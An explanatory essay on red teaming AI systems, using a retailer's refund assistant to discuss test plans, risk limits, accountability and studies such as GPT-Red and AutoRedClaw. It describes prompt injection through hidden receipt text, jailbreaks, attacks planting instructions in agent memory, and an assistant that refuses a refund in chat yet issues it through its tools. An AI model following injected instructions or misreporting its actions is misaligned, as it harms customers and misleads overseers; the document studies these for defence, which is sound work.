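# Automated and human-led red teaming of AI systems, and who answers for the risk that remains

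## What red teaming, assurance and residual risk mean

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it, with permission, to find out how it fails. A tester might try to make a chatbot give dangerous advice or disclose a stranger's address. The practice came to AI from the military and computer security. At first people wrote most of the attacks by hand, but software now writes and sends many of them, and often also assesses whether each one worked.

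Suppose a retailer has built a support assistant for its website, using a model licensed from an outside developer. The assistant looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. Before the launch, a testing tool sends it 20,000 attacks and reports no failures. Who may say that the assistant is safe enough, and on what grounds?

A red-teaming tool cannot decide whether a system is safe enough to launch, because that means weighing the remaining risk against the benefit of launching. A count of failed attacks does not include that comparison or even measure the remaining risk. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which described one of the first automated methods, treats a clean result as evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases". *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from CSET, a policy research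 centre at Georgetown University, says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, and that people often mistake its results for a guarantee. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources, and their findings vary with the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

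If the retailer's 20,000 attacks were all single messages, they are weak evidence of how the system handles a customer who argues for a refund over ten turns, and no evidence of how it handles instructions hidden in an uploaded receipt. The zero may also come from the scoring program, which will report no failures if it does not recognise an improper refund. Whoever approves the launch therefore needs to know what the tests covered and has to make a judgement about the rest.

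### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Automated red teaming | Red teaming in which software, usually another AI model, writes, sends and often scores the attacks | A model writes 20,000 messages that seek refunds nobody is owed. |
| Human-led red teaming | Red teaming in which named people choose the targets, judge the results and answer for the conclusions, with or without automated tools | The security lead picks refunds as the target and personally reads the doubtful transcripts. |
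| Threat model | A statement of who might attack or suffer harm, by what means, with what access and to what end | A customer with an ordinary account uses the chat window to get money back for goods they kept. |
| Prompt injection | Text or other content that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user | A line hidden in an uploaded receipt makes the assistant approve a refund. |
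| Jailbreak | An input that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden | A customer gets the assistant to explain how to forge a receipt. |
| Judge | The program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded | A second model reads each transcript and marks any improper refund. |
| Attack success rate | The share of attacks, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reached the goal; the figure means little without its denominator | Thirty improper refunds in 20,000 messages would be 0.15%, but if all thirty fell in one of ten scenarios, the rate by scenario would be 10%. |
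| Assurance | Giving a decision-maker or the public justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements | The board sees the test results, their limits, and an argument that improper refunds will stay below an agreed sum. |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards are in place, including risk from failures nobody has found | Even with the $200 cap, customers may obtain refunds by a route the testers never tried. |
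| Risk acceptance | A recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to operate a system despite its residual risk | The operations director signs a record that the retailer will launch and bear the losses that remain. |
| Accountable person | The one named person who must answer for a decision, as distinct from those who carry out the work | If the launch goes badly, that director explains it to the board, and the testers do not. |
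| Developer and deployer | The developer makes the model or system; the deployer puts it to use under its own authority | The company that trained the model is the developer, and the retailer is the deployer. |

People use "red teaming" in different senses. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (NTIA, 2024) defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, also include updating the model afterwards. At the DEF CON hacker conference, CSET (2024) found that the term had mostly narrowed to mean typing prompts into a language model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to that narrowing and want red teams to question the whole project, starting with whether it needs AI. *From Battlefield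 to Boardroom* (2026) adds "governance" red teaming, which tests whether oversight and accountability still function under attack. A supplier who tells the retailer "we red-teamed it" could mean any of these. Red teaming in the first two senses would probably never reveal that nobody at the retailer is on duty at weekends to switch refunds off.

Organisations decide which residual risks to accept, avoid, transfer or monitor, as *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes, and they usually keep a register of them. The register can include failures that testers found and nobody fixed, but not failures that nobody has found. If a test finds no failures, any that remain are undiscovered and therefore missing from the register.

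### What testing, evaluation, audit and certification can conclude

Engineers and standards bodies distinguished these activities long before language models existed. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a specified procedure. Testing produces information but does not include an attestation, the formal statement that the object fulfils its requirements. The retailer's tool can show only that this version resisted these 20,000 messages, by this judge's count.

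Evaluation is the broader term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it. An evaluator may therefore go beyond the count and conclude, say, that the assistant handles refund fraud well and privacy poorly. The paper reserves "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. Red teaming is a form of evaluation. *AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, places it within the established framework of software testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

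An auditor works from records as much as from the system. Carnahan and Phelps quote a standards definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for establishing how far an organisation or product meets specified requirements. An auditor could confirm that the retailer attacked the same version it launched and that a person checked the judge's work, but the assistant could still pay out improper refunds. Usage of "audit" also varies. NTIA acknowledges that companies can audit their own systems but uses the word only for independent evaluations.

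Certification is an attestation by a third party. When the maker issues the attestation, it is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. Either one covers only the requirements it is based on. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, which is not shown to be safe by meeting a standard that covers the cord but ignores the heating element. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes technical standards for AI systems, and for the firms that assure them, as still under development.

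Hiring an outside firm does not by itself make an assessment independent. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines an activity as first-party when the provider of the object being assessed carries it out, second-party when someone with a user's interest in the object does, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. An external body that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party activity. If the retailer pays consultants to attack its assistant and directs their work, the assessment is therefore first-party.

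A sound certificate from a genuine third party establishes that the assistant meets a requirement. Someone at the retailer must still judge whether meeting that requirement is enough to justify the launch, given these customers and the amount of money at stake.

### Doing the work, being accountable and being liable

A tool can generate attacks, score them, draft the findings and recommend a launch. Its recommendation may be better than the director's own guess, but the director still decides whether to launch.

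NTIA defines AI accountability as the process of holding entities answerable for the risks or harms of the systems they develop or deploy, and treats evaluations as "inputs" to that process. Regulators, courts and markets usually determine the consequences. Definitions differ slightly, since the OECD's guidance separates accountability from responsibility and liability, while a joint US–EU glossary includes responsibility in accountability. Under any of these definitions, the accountable party must be able to give reasons for a decision and to face consequences if the reasons were bad. A program can print a justification, but nobody can dismiss it, fine it or bar it from office. It also has no authority to refuse a launch unless a person gives it that authority, and that person is then answerable for doing so.

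Liability is the legal exposure for harm, typically a duty to pay compensation or a penalty. The law places it on people and on organisations such as companies, not on testing programs. A customer whose address the assistant leaked cannot sue the tool that failed to find the leak, though the tool's vendor may face a claim. Liability and accountability can also fall on different parties. The operations director answers to the board for the launch, while the retailer as a company may owe the customer compensation. The retailer also cannot assume that using another firm's model protects it. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* warns that a deployer may have legal obligations even for a model that another firm supplied and the deployer understands poorly.

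In practice the links between these roles are weak. *Accountable partial understanding* describes an executive who accepts a risk from a summary, an operator who later encounters the same risk as an ambiguous system state, and an auditor who has to work out whether the two match. If the director had signed for "minor refund errors" and the night shift then watched hundreds of $199 refunds go out, the director's acceptance would mean very little. Rules on who may accept which risks exist largely to prevent this.

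### Where the practice came from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the term "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security, using independent evaluators to imitate attacks on classified systems. By the 1990s, companies were hiring "tiger teams" to do similar work. In each case, the people who played the adversary were not the ones who decided what to do about the results.

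Two studies from 2022 extended red teaming to language models, one by machine and one by hand. Perez and colleagues, at DeepMind and New York University, built a loop in which one language model writes a test question, the target model replies, and a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) decides whether the reply is harmful. Their target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When they trained the attacking model to maximise offensive replies, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of that attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". An attacker that repeatedly exploits one weakness can therefore have a high success rate but narrow coverage, and the attacking models that developers now train for this work have the same problem. Perez and colleagues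 also warned that a flawed classifier could miss whole kinds of failure, and they offered the method as a complement to manual testing.

Ganguli and colleagues, at Anthropic, recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions with different safety measures. At each turn of a conversation the attacker saw two replies and chose the more harmful, and at the end rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the attackers' judgement. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no such trend. At every size, the version hardest to attack was one that generated sixteen replies and offered the least harmful. It tended to stay harmless by being evasive, however, so its resistance to attack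 did not make it a good assistant. The attacks also came from a narrower group than the headcount suggests, since about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of them.

### From fixed tests to people working alone

Red teaming ranges from automated to human-led. At the automated end, software replays a fixed set of prompts against each new version of a system. This is inexpensive and repeatable, but the prompts do not adapt to the target, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that the more automated approaches blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking. Machine search under human direction is a step closer to the human-led end. In the work of Perez and colleagues, a person wrote a one-sentence instruction, looked at samples and revised the instruction, usually within minutes, while the model produced the questions.

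In some red teaming, people attack with the help of tools. In DEF CON's 2024 exercise, which CSET followed, every participant used the same open-source testing framework against a single model. A flaw counted only if it significantly violated the model's published description, and participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce it. The framework automated the repetitive work, while human judges worked through the weekend to assess every report. In other red teaming, such as the crowdworker study, people work without tools like these. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists the drawbacks of that approach: it needs skilled staff and a lot of time, and it can be inconsistent and miss some routes of attack. The review favours hybrids in which people keep strategic oversight.

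Human choices shape all red teaming, even when it is fully automated. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners which show that a team's goals shape the attack data it builds, and that the data in turn determine the threshold for calling an attack successful. Only three of the participants reported developing techniques for multi-turn conversations, though they saw these as closer to real use. An automated tool that uses data without multi-turn attacks will also leave them out, and its report will not mention the omission.

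The person who leads the work and answers for it therefore need not be the one who types the attacks. Suppose the retailer's security lead chooses refunds as the target, defines an improper refund, reads a sample of the transcripts that the judge marked as harmless, and signs the conclusion. That exercise is human-led even if a machine wrote all 20,000 messages. Now suppose that ten contractors type attacks from a vendor's script and enter the outcomes in a dashboard that nobody reads. The retailer then has no one who can explain what the results mean, even though people typed every attack.

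## Setting the scope, the limits and the decision-maker before testing

The retailer should have a signed test plan before anyone sends an attack. The plan records which system the testers will attack, which failures matter, how much failure the retailer can tolerate, and who decides whether to launch.

The retailer has built everything in its assistant except the licensed model. From past refund fraud, it expects about 100 hostile attempts a day.

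| Item | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| System version | The assistant as it will launch: the exact model version, its written instructions, the filters, the order and refund tools, and the $200 cap |
| Threat model | Customers with ordinary accounts, fraud rings with many accounts, and outsiders who hide instructions in receipts; about 100 hostile attempts a day |
| Harms that count | A refund that nobody is owed; disclosure of another customer's data |
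| Testers' access | Test accounts on a full copy of the shop with invented customers, and logs of every tool call; no access to the model's internals |
| Limit on refunds | Unauthorised refunds stay under $20,000 a year at the upper 95% bound |
| Limit on data leaks | The retailer fixes any leak, then shows that the attack succeeds in under 1% of attempts |
| Accountable person | The operations director, who can postpone the launch or switch refunds off |

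The upper 95% bound is the cautious end of an estimate, calculated by a method that gives too low a figure at most one time in twenty. The refund limit allows some failures, roughly one success in 365 hostile attempts if every bad refund is for the full $200. The rule on leaks is stricter at first, because a single leak requires a repair. Its second half is looser. If all 100 daily attempts used the repaired route, a leak rate just under 1% would mean nearly one leak a day. The director might accept that for a rare attack, but should know it when signing.

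Access affects what testers can find. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, calls for a plan that states in advance whether testers see only inputs and outputs, the model's weights, or its internal activity. The retailer's testers cannot see the model's weights or internal activity, but they need the tool logs because the assistant can refuse a refund in the chat and issue it anyway. A tester who reads only the chat would wrongly record a successful refusal.

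### Threat models in practice

A threat model can start from existing rules. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, recommends turning a rule about users into a requirement on safeguards. For example, "Customers may not claim refunds for goods they kept" becomes "the assistant must not pay such claims". The Institute also advises developers to state their assumptions and which attackers they have in mind. The retailer's plan assumes that attackers have no staff login. If warehouse workers can use the assistant with extra privileges, that assumption is false and the tests will not cover the people best placed to commit fraud. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts overlook insiders.

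They also suggest asking, when a project begins, what the system must never do. CSET (2025) raises the opposite possibility of closely restricting what the model may do and having the red team test that boundary. This second approach seems better for refunds, because "Refund only a returned order on the logged-in customer's own account" is one rule to attack, whereas a list of forbidden refunds could be endless. The approach is less useful for what the assistant writes, because nobody can list every acceptable sentence.

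The estimate of 100 hostile attempts a day is also part of the threat model. If the true number is 1,000, the expected loss is ten times higher for the same test results. The plan should therefore record who made the estimate and what data they used.

### Why the limits come first

Suppose the retailer sets no limit, and the launch date is already public when the tests point to losses of $26,000 a year. The director may decide that $30,000 was always tolerable. Perhaps it was, but nobody can tell whether that figure reflects what the retailer can afford or what the tests showed. If the plan had already set a limit of $20,000, the director could still launch, but would have to raise the limit openly and give a reason.

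A team that chooses its scoring method after seeing the results can also influence its findings. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models, using a main plan registered in advance. Replacing the model that judged refusals with a simple keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

Whether testers count prompts or responses can decide if a model passes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of the published report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts. The share of responses could be far lower, but the report does not include the number needed to calculate it. If the limit were 1%, the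 model would fail when measured by prompts but might pass when measured by responses. The retailer should therefore define an "attempt" before testing, for example as a single message or as a whole conversation in which a customer argues for a refund.

Automation adds to the temptation because it makes another run so easy. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried before choosing one. Trying fifteen may be legitimate, but researchers may also have kept the fifteenth because it gave the result they expected. The paper also proposes that they decide in advance how to treat malformed, refused or filtered responses. If some of the retailer's test conversations crash halfway, counting them as safe will lower the measured failure rate.

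Gringras describes advance registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. One exception is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which registered its forecasts and scoring rules before the researchers looked at data from real-world use of GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but before seeing the outcomes, then found an error in their registered estimates after seeing them. They disclosed the results at each stage, so readers can see what the corrections changed. Gringras also had to file an addendum, after realising that questions meant to test sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not test a safety property. Registering a plan does not guarantee that it is sound, but it leaves a record of what changed and when.

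Red teamers could fairly object that their work is exploratory and that nobody can set a limit for a failure they haven't imagined. The retailer's rule on leaks allows for this by letting testers explore freely until they find a leak. The repaired assistant then undergoes a new test against the 1% limit that the director set beforehand.

The EU's AI Act requires limits to be set in advance for some systems. Article 9(8), in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing of high-risk AI systems before they reach the market or enter service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to their intended purpose. A metric is the quantity measured, such as the share of attempts that end in a bad refund. A probabilistic threshold is the required level, expressed as a probability. Article 9 sets no figures, so a provider could formally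 comply with a lenient threshold, though it must separately judge the remaining risk acceptable.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the wording of Article 9 unchanged but postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The Omnibus also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the technical access the provider needs to comply. A refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but the retailer could sensibly copy both rules, and should ask for the access before signing the model contract.

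The retailer still has to find its own numbers. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for building an assessment around objectives that the organisation must supply. Kaur shows how to use stated costs to work out how strong the evidence must be. Let *L* be the cost of launching an unsafe system divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let *O* be the odds, before testing, that the system is unsafe. Launching is worthwhile only if the odds after testing are no higher than 1/*L*, so a clean result justifies launching only if it multiplies the original odds by 1/(*L* × *O*) or less.

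Suppose an unsafe launch costs 100 times as much as a delay, and the system is initially as likely to be unsafe as acceptable. Testing then has to cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 independent attempts without a failure if "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means 0.5%. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097. The retailer needs to know this before it pays for any testing. If it cannot afford a test that would meet its standard, it should consider changing the design, for instance by lowering the $200 cap.

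### The threat-model coverage gap

A retailer could set all its limits in advance and still leave out the harm that matters most. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a threat model's writers had in mind and the people who will actually use the system. Benchmark designers decide which harms, attacks and settings to include, and today they mostly write in English and assume American or British law. Software can search their list more thoroughly without revealing that an entry is missing.

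Gaikwad draws the argument from two older fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. Researchers later showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing a device or measuring its electric current, or break a system by causing hardware errors.

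The US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Makers of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

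Both histories show that a sound test does not reveal problems outside its scope. They give weaker support to Gaikwad's further claim that the remedy came from outside the original community, because the papers on timing attacks and provoked hardware errors appeared at CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT, the cryptographers' own conferences. The drug trials also differ from red teaming. The FDA had excluded women by a written rule, so anyone could see who was missing and the agency could reverse the rule, whereas a red team rarely has a list of what it forgot. The oximeters illustrate a different problem, since researchers had documented the error by 2005 and no fix followed.

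Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It used 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies to the English requests and 35 to the 375 translated ones (9.3%). This evidence is limited because the translations all come from the same 75 requests and no native speaker checked the replies. I still consider it sufficient reason to test every language the retailer's customers use.

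However, it does not show that only people can find such gaps. The harms came from an existing English list, and software did everything else once someone had thought to add the languages.

Gaikwad accepts that fixing problems after launch helps to close the gap, but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news and so miss people whose complaints never reach it. The retailer would have the same problem if its complaint form were only in English. Gaikwad also says the argument would be refuted if, for example, an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do.

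In the note, Gaikwad proposes judging evaluations on two axes. Search efficiency is how well testers find failures within the stated threat model, and Gaikwad recommends automation for this. Threat-model expansion is how quickly they find kinds of harm that nobody had listed. The retailer's 20,000 messages might score very high on the first and zero on the second. To raise the second score, the security lead could ask call-centre staff and customers who shop in other languages what goes wrong for them, and add their answers to the plan before the automated run. But expansion is hard to score, because a team that finds no new kinds of harm may have searched poorly or may have started with a good list.

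### Testing the whole system, and being able to stop it

If the retailer's vendor sends all 20,000 attacks to the model without its tools, the count of improper refunds will be zero however the model responds, because it has no way to issue refunds. CSET nevertheless found that most red-teaming exercises test individual models in isolation, partly because testers have limited time.

In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, both alone and inside a six-agent sales assistant. Attacks on the model alone achieved 15 of 38 harmful objectives. The researchers then retried 15 of the 23 failed objectives inside the assistant, and some succeeded. Some attacks that had worked on the model alone failed inside the assistant. Part of the difference may reflect effort, since the attacker had five rounds inside the assistant, compared with four outside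 it, and could try at 29 different steps there.

Gringras tested three kinds of scaffold, the software that wraps a model and organises its work, and got more mixed results. Two of them changed average safety scores by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a task into parts for separate model calls, lowered the average by 7.3 points, largely because the splitting removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The effects also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The retailer therefore cannot work out from the developer's published scores how its own assistant will behave.

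Majumdar and colleagues, writing in July 2025, want the scope to include the organisation. They set out questions for seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement, and would have red teams examine development processes, incentives and working conditions alongside the product. At the retailer, a red team might ask whether staff see so many false alarms that they would ignore a wave of $199 refunds, or whether the director's bonus depends on the launch date. An inquiry this broad has no obvious end, and they concede that it would be difficult to coordinate and that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI. The retailer could still run a small version, in which testers issue bogus refunds in the copy of the shop on a Saturday night and time how long it takes someone to switch refunds off.

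The plan also fails if nobody named in it can stop the launch. Suppose the security lead learns on Thursday that estimated losses exceed the $20,000 limit, and the launch is on Monday. If the lead can only "raise concerns", the limit is only advisory. The retailer's plan gives the operations director the power to stop the launch, and it should name a deputy for when the director is away. It should also specify what happens if the results are late or incomplete, such as launching the assistant with refunds switched off.

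## Running automated red teaming

Once the plan is signed, the retailer's security lead can start attacking the copy of the shop. The lead first chooses a goal, such as a refund for an order that nobody returned. Most automated tools then repeat the same loop. The tool proposes an attack, sends it to the assistant, and logs the reply and any call to the refund system. A judge decides whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, the tool revises the attack and tries again, until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

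The methods differ mainly in how they revise attacks. In a fixed test set, the attacks stay the same. Search methods alter an attack step by step and keep the changes that bring the target closer to failing. A prompted attacker is an ordinary language model told to attack, read the reply and try something else. A trained attacker is a model that was rewarded during training for successful attacks.

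| Method | Cost | Access needed | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Cheap to run, but people must write and refresh it | Inputs and outputs | None: every version gets the same prompts |
| Search | Many queries for each attack | Often the model's internals | Fits one target closely; the attacks often fail on others |
| Prompted attacker | A fee for each attempt, no training | Inputs and outputs, ideally tool logs | Revises after each reply and can take on a new goal at once, unless it refuses |
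| Trained attacker | Expensive to build, then similar to a prompted attacker | Inputs and outputs, plus models to train against | High, especially for the kinds of attack it trained on |

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same number of queries to attack one OpenAI model. An attacker that saw the result of each attempt before making the next succeeded more often than one making independent attempts, particularly when the number of queries was large.

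A retailer can use the cheaper methods. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that let one operator run 674 attacks on a mid-size Meta model in about three hours, though a comprehensive assessment would take days. A trained attacker model can also be small. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters and improved its attacks even for goals absent from its training.

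### How GPT-Red works

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is an attacker trained on a much larger scale and specialises in prompt injection. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. This training took roughly as much computing power as the same stage did for OpenAI's recent flagship models.

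In each exercise, a second model, the defender, works on an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a set of emails. At a point where the defender reads outside content, OpenAI lets GPT-Red edit one email, one search result, or a few unprivileged files, but not the defender's own instructions. GPT-Red sees the user's latest request and the original content, and receives a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.

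GPT-Red then practises by writing a draft attack to a file and passing the file to a querying tool, which places the draft in the defender's task and runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did, often with the probabilities it gave to each piece of text, and feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can edit the file and try again, or write code that tests many variants at once, but only the attack it finally submits counts.

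A mix of programs and language models checks that the attack obeys the rules before it is scored. For example, the attack may have to match the normal format of a tool's output or stay under a length limit. Invalid attacks get no credit, because GPT-Red could otherwise win by editing something that no real outsider could reach. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also rejects conversations that no plausible user would hold, and attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate it.

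GPT-Red is rewarded when a valid attack achieves the goal, and the defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the original task. If the defender were rewarded only for resisting, it could learn to do nothing. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible one. GPT-Red is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it. OpenAI updates both models and repeats the exercise, a method called self-play. As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another.

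When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths, so it had to look for each one's weakness. In one demonstration with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the other eight.

OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6 and held some material back for testing. It ranked the attacks by how often they worked, then trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all coding tasks in which the model edits and runs software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, and 89% in the best case.

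Two further tests used scenarios from a 2025 public competition in prompt injection. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded, and none of the human competitors' attacks worked when OpenAI replayed them against the model. GPT-Red had beaten the human competitors at attacking an older model.

### When one attacker both trains and tests a model

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are placed in the user's own message. But GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so the low rate could mean that it resists injections in general, or that it has learned patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks.

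The held-out tests only partly separate these explanations. GPT-Red still produced the stronger half of the attacks, as well as those in the unfamiliar coding tasks. The human attacks are independent, but they targeted older models and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6. A better test would use an equally persistent attacker that had no part in the training.

The 0.05% is also a rate per attempt, so an attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed at least once. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give nearly a 10% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a good attacker learns from each one.

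Jailbreak testing shows how much a separate attacker can add to a developer's own search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a large automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being adapted to each one. With the best jailbreak, the model initially solved 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks, and it solved none after OpenAI added more safeguards. The AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing, often within hours.

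The Institute's success shows that a developer can reduce the success rate of its own best attack to zero while other attacks remain easy for a well-informed tester to find. The Institute had advantages that criminals lack, including the exact wording of the policy and live readings from the safety classifiers, so its speed is a poor guide to how long an ordinary attacker would need. Its success also doesn't count directly against GPT-Red, which had less training on jailbreaks.

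The retailer could have the same problem on a small scale. If a vendor tunes and certifies the assistant's filters with the same tool, the security lead should ask for a second tool, or a person, that played no part in the tuning. The judge used for the final test should also be separate from the one used in training. Padmakumar and colleagues used a language model as the judge in training, then measured success on new goals with detectors that their attacker had never trained against.

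The lead should also ask when the tuning began. Wallace and colleagues date the first use of GPT-Red's precursors in training to GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's announcement dates it to GPT-5.3. Anyone using GPT-5.2 as the baseline for a before-and-after comparison needs to know which is right.

### Measuring coverage and repeatability

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures the variety of attacks better than a simple count does. Its tool attacks assistants that keep instructions, memories and reusable skills from one session to the next. The paper lists nine risks, such as stolen passwords or destroyed files, and twelve attack strategies, such as posing as a higher authority. The tool tracks for how many of the 108 possible pairs of risk and strategy it has found a successful attack.

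Without guidance, a generator tends to return to a few familiar pairs. AutoRedClaw therefore keeps a tally of each pair and a summary of recurring patterns, and instructs the generator to favour neglected pairs and avoid those patterns. Li and colleagues ran it in two settings. The first tested whether an attack could plant a malicious instruction in the assistant's stored files, and the second tested whether an instruction already there would cause harm. The first 500 successful attacks covered more than 65 pairs in the first setting and more than 95 in the second. After 1,500 generated samples, the success rates were 20.1% and 46.1%, at no more than $0.10 per success.

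One success is enough to fill a pair, so this measures breadth and not how thoroughly the tool tested each pair. An empty pair is also ambiguous: perhaps the system resisted, or perhaps the tool hardly tried. The retailer should record attempts as well as successes. Suppose its 20,000 attacks break down like this:

| Harm | Pleading hardship | Posing as staff | Hiding instructions in a receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
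| A refund that nobody is owed | 0 of 9,000 | 0 of 7,000 | 0 of 40 |
| Another customer's data | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 1,960 | Not tried |

The overall result is still zero failures in 20,000, but the last column contains almost no testing. The security lead can spend the next day's budget on that column. Any harms that call-centre staff and customers suggested need their own rows.

Repeatability matters because an attacker that fails today may succeed tomorrow against an unchanged target. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured this with 400 automated break-in attempts, 100 for each of four older models, on a server built for the test with three known weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three in 85 of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56, and a small Qwen model in 25.

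An attacker that succeeds one time in four has a 42% chance of failing three times in a row, so a team that ran the Qwen model three times could easily have concluded that the server was secure. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of attacker and target. Even then, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 10 for 100 runs.

Gemini, the most reliable attacker, varied its attacks less than GPT-4o-mini did. Among the three models that Erdem ran at the same randomness setting, Gemini followed 48 distinct sequences of attack stages in its 100 runs, and GPT-4o-mini followed 98. The retailer might use a consistent attacker to confirm that a repair works and a varied one to look for new problems.

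### Who or what judges the result

When a successful attack leaves a trace, a program can check for it. The retailer's program can look in the refund ledger for a payment on an order that nobody returned. Li and colleagues judge attacks this way, by inspecting files and application records after each run. A program is less useful when success depends on what an answer means. A language model or a person should judge, for example, whether an answer would help someone forge a receipt.

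Any judge can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless result marked as a successful attack, and a false negative is a successful attack marked as harmless. Program checks are prone to both. For example, a program that checks whether a file is gone will record a success if the file was missing from the start, even if the assistant ignored the attack. Li and colleagues therefore reject any case whose success condition already holds before the run.

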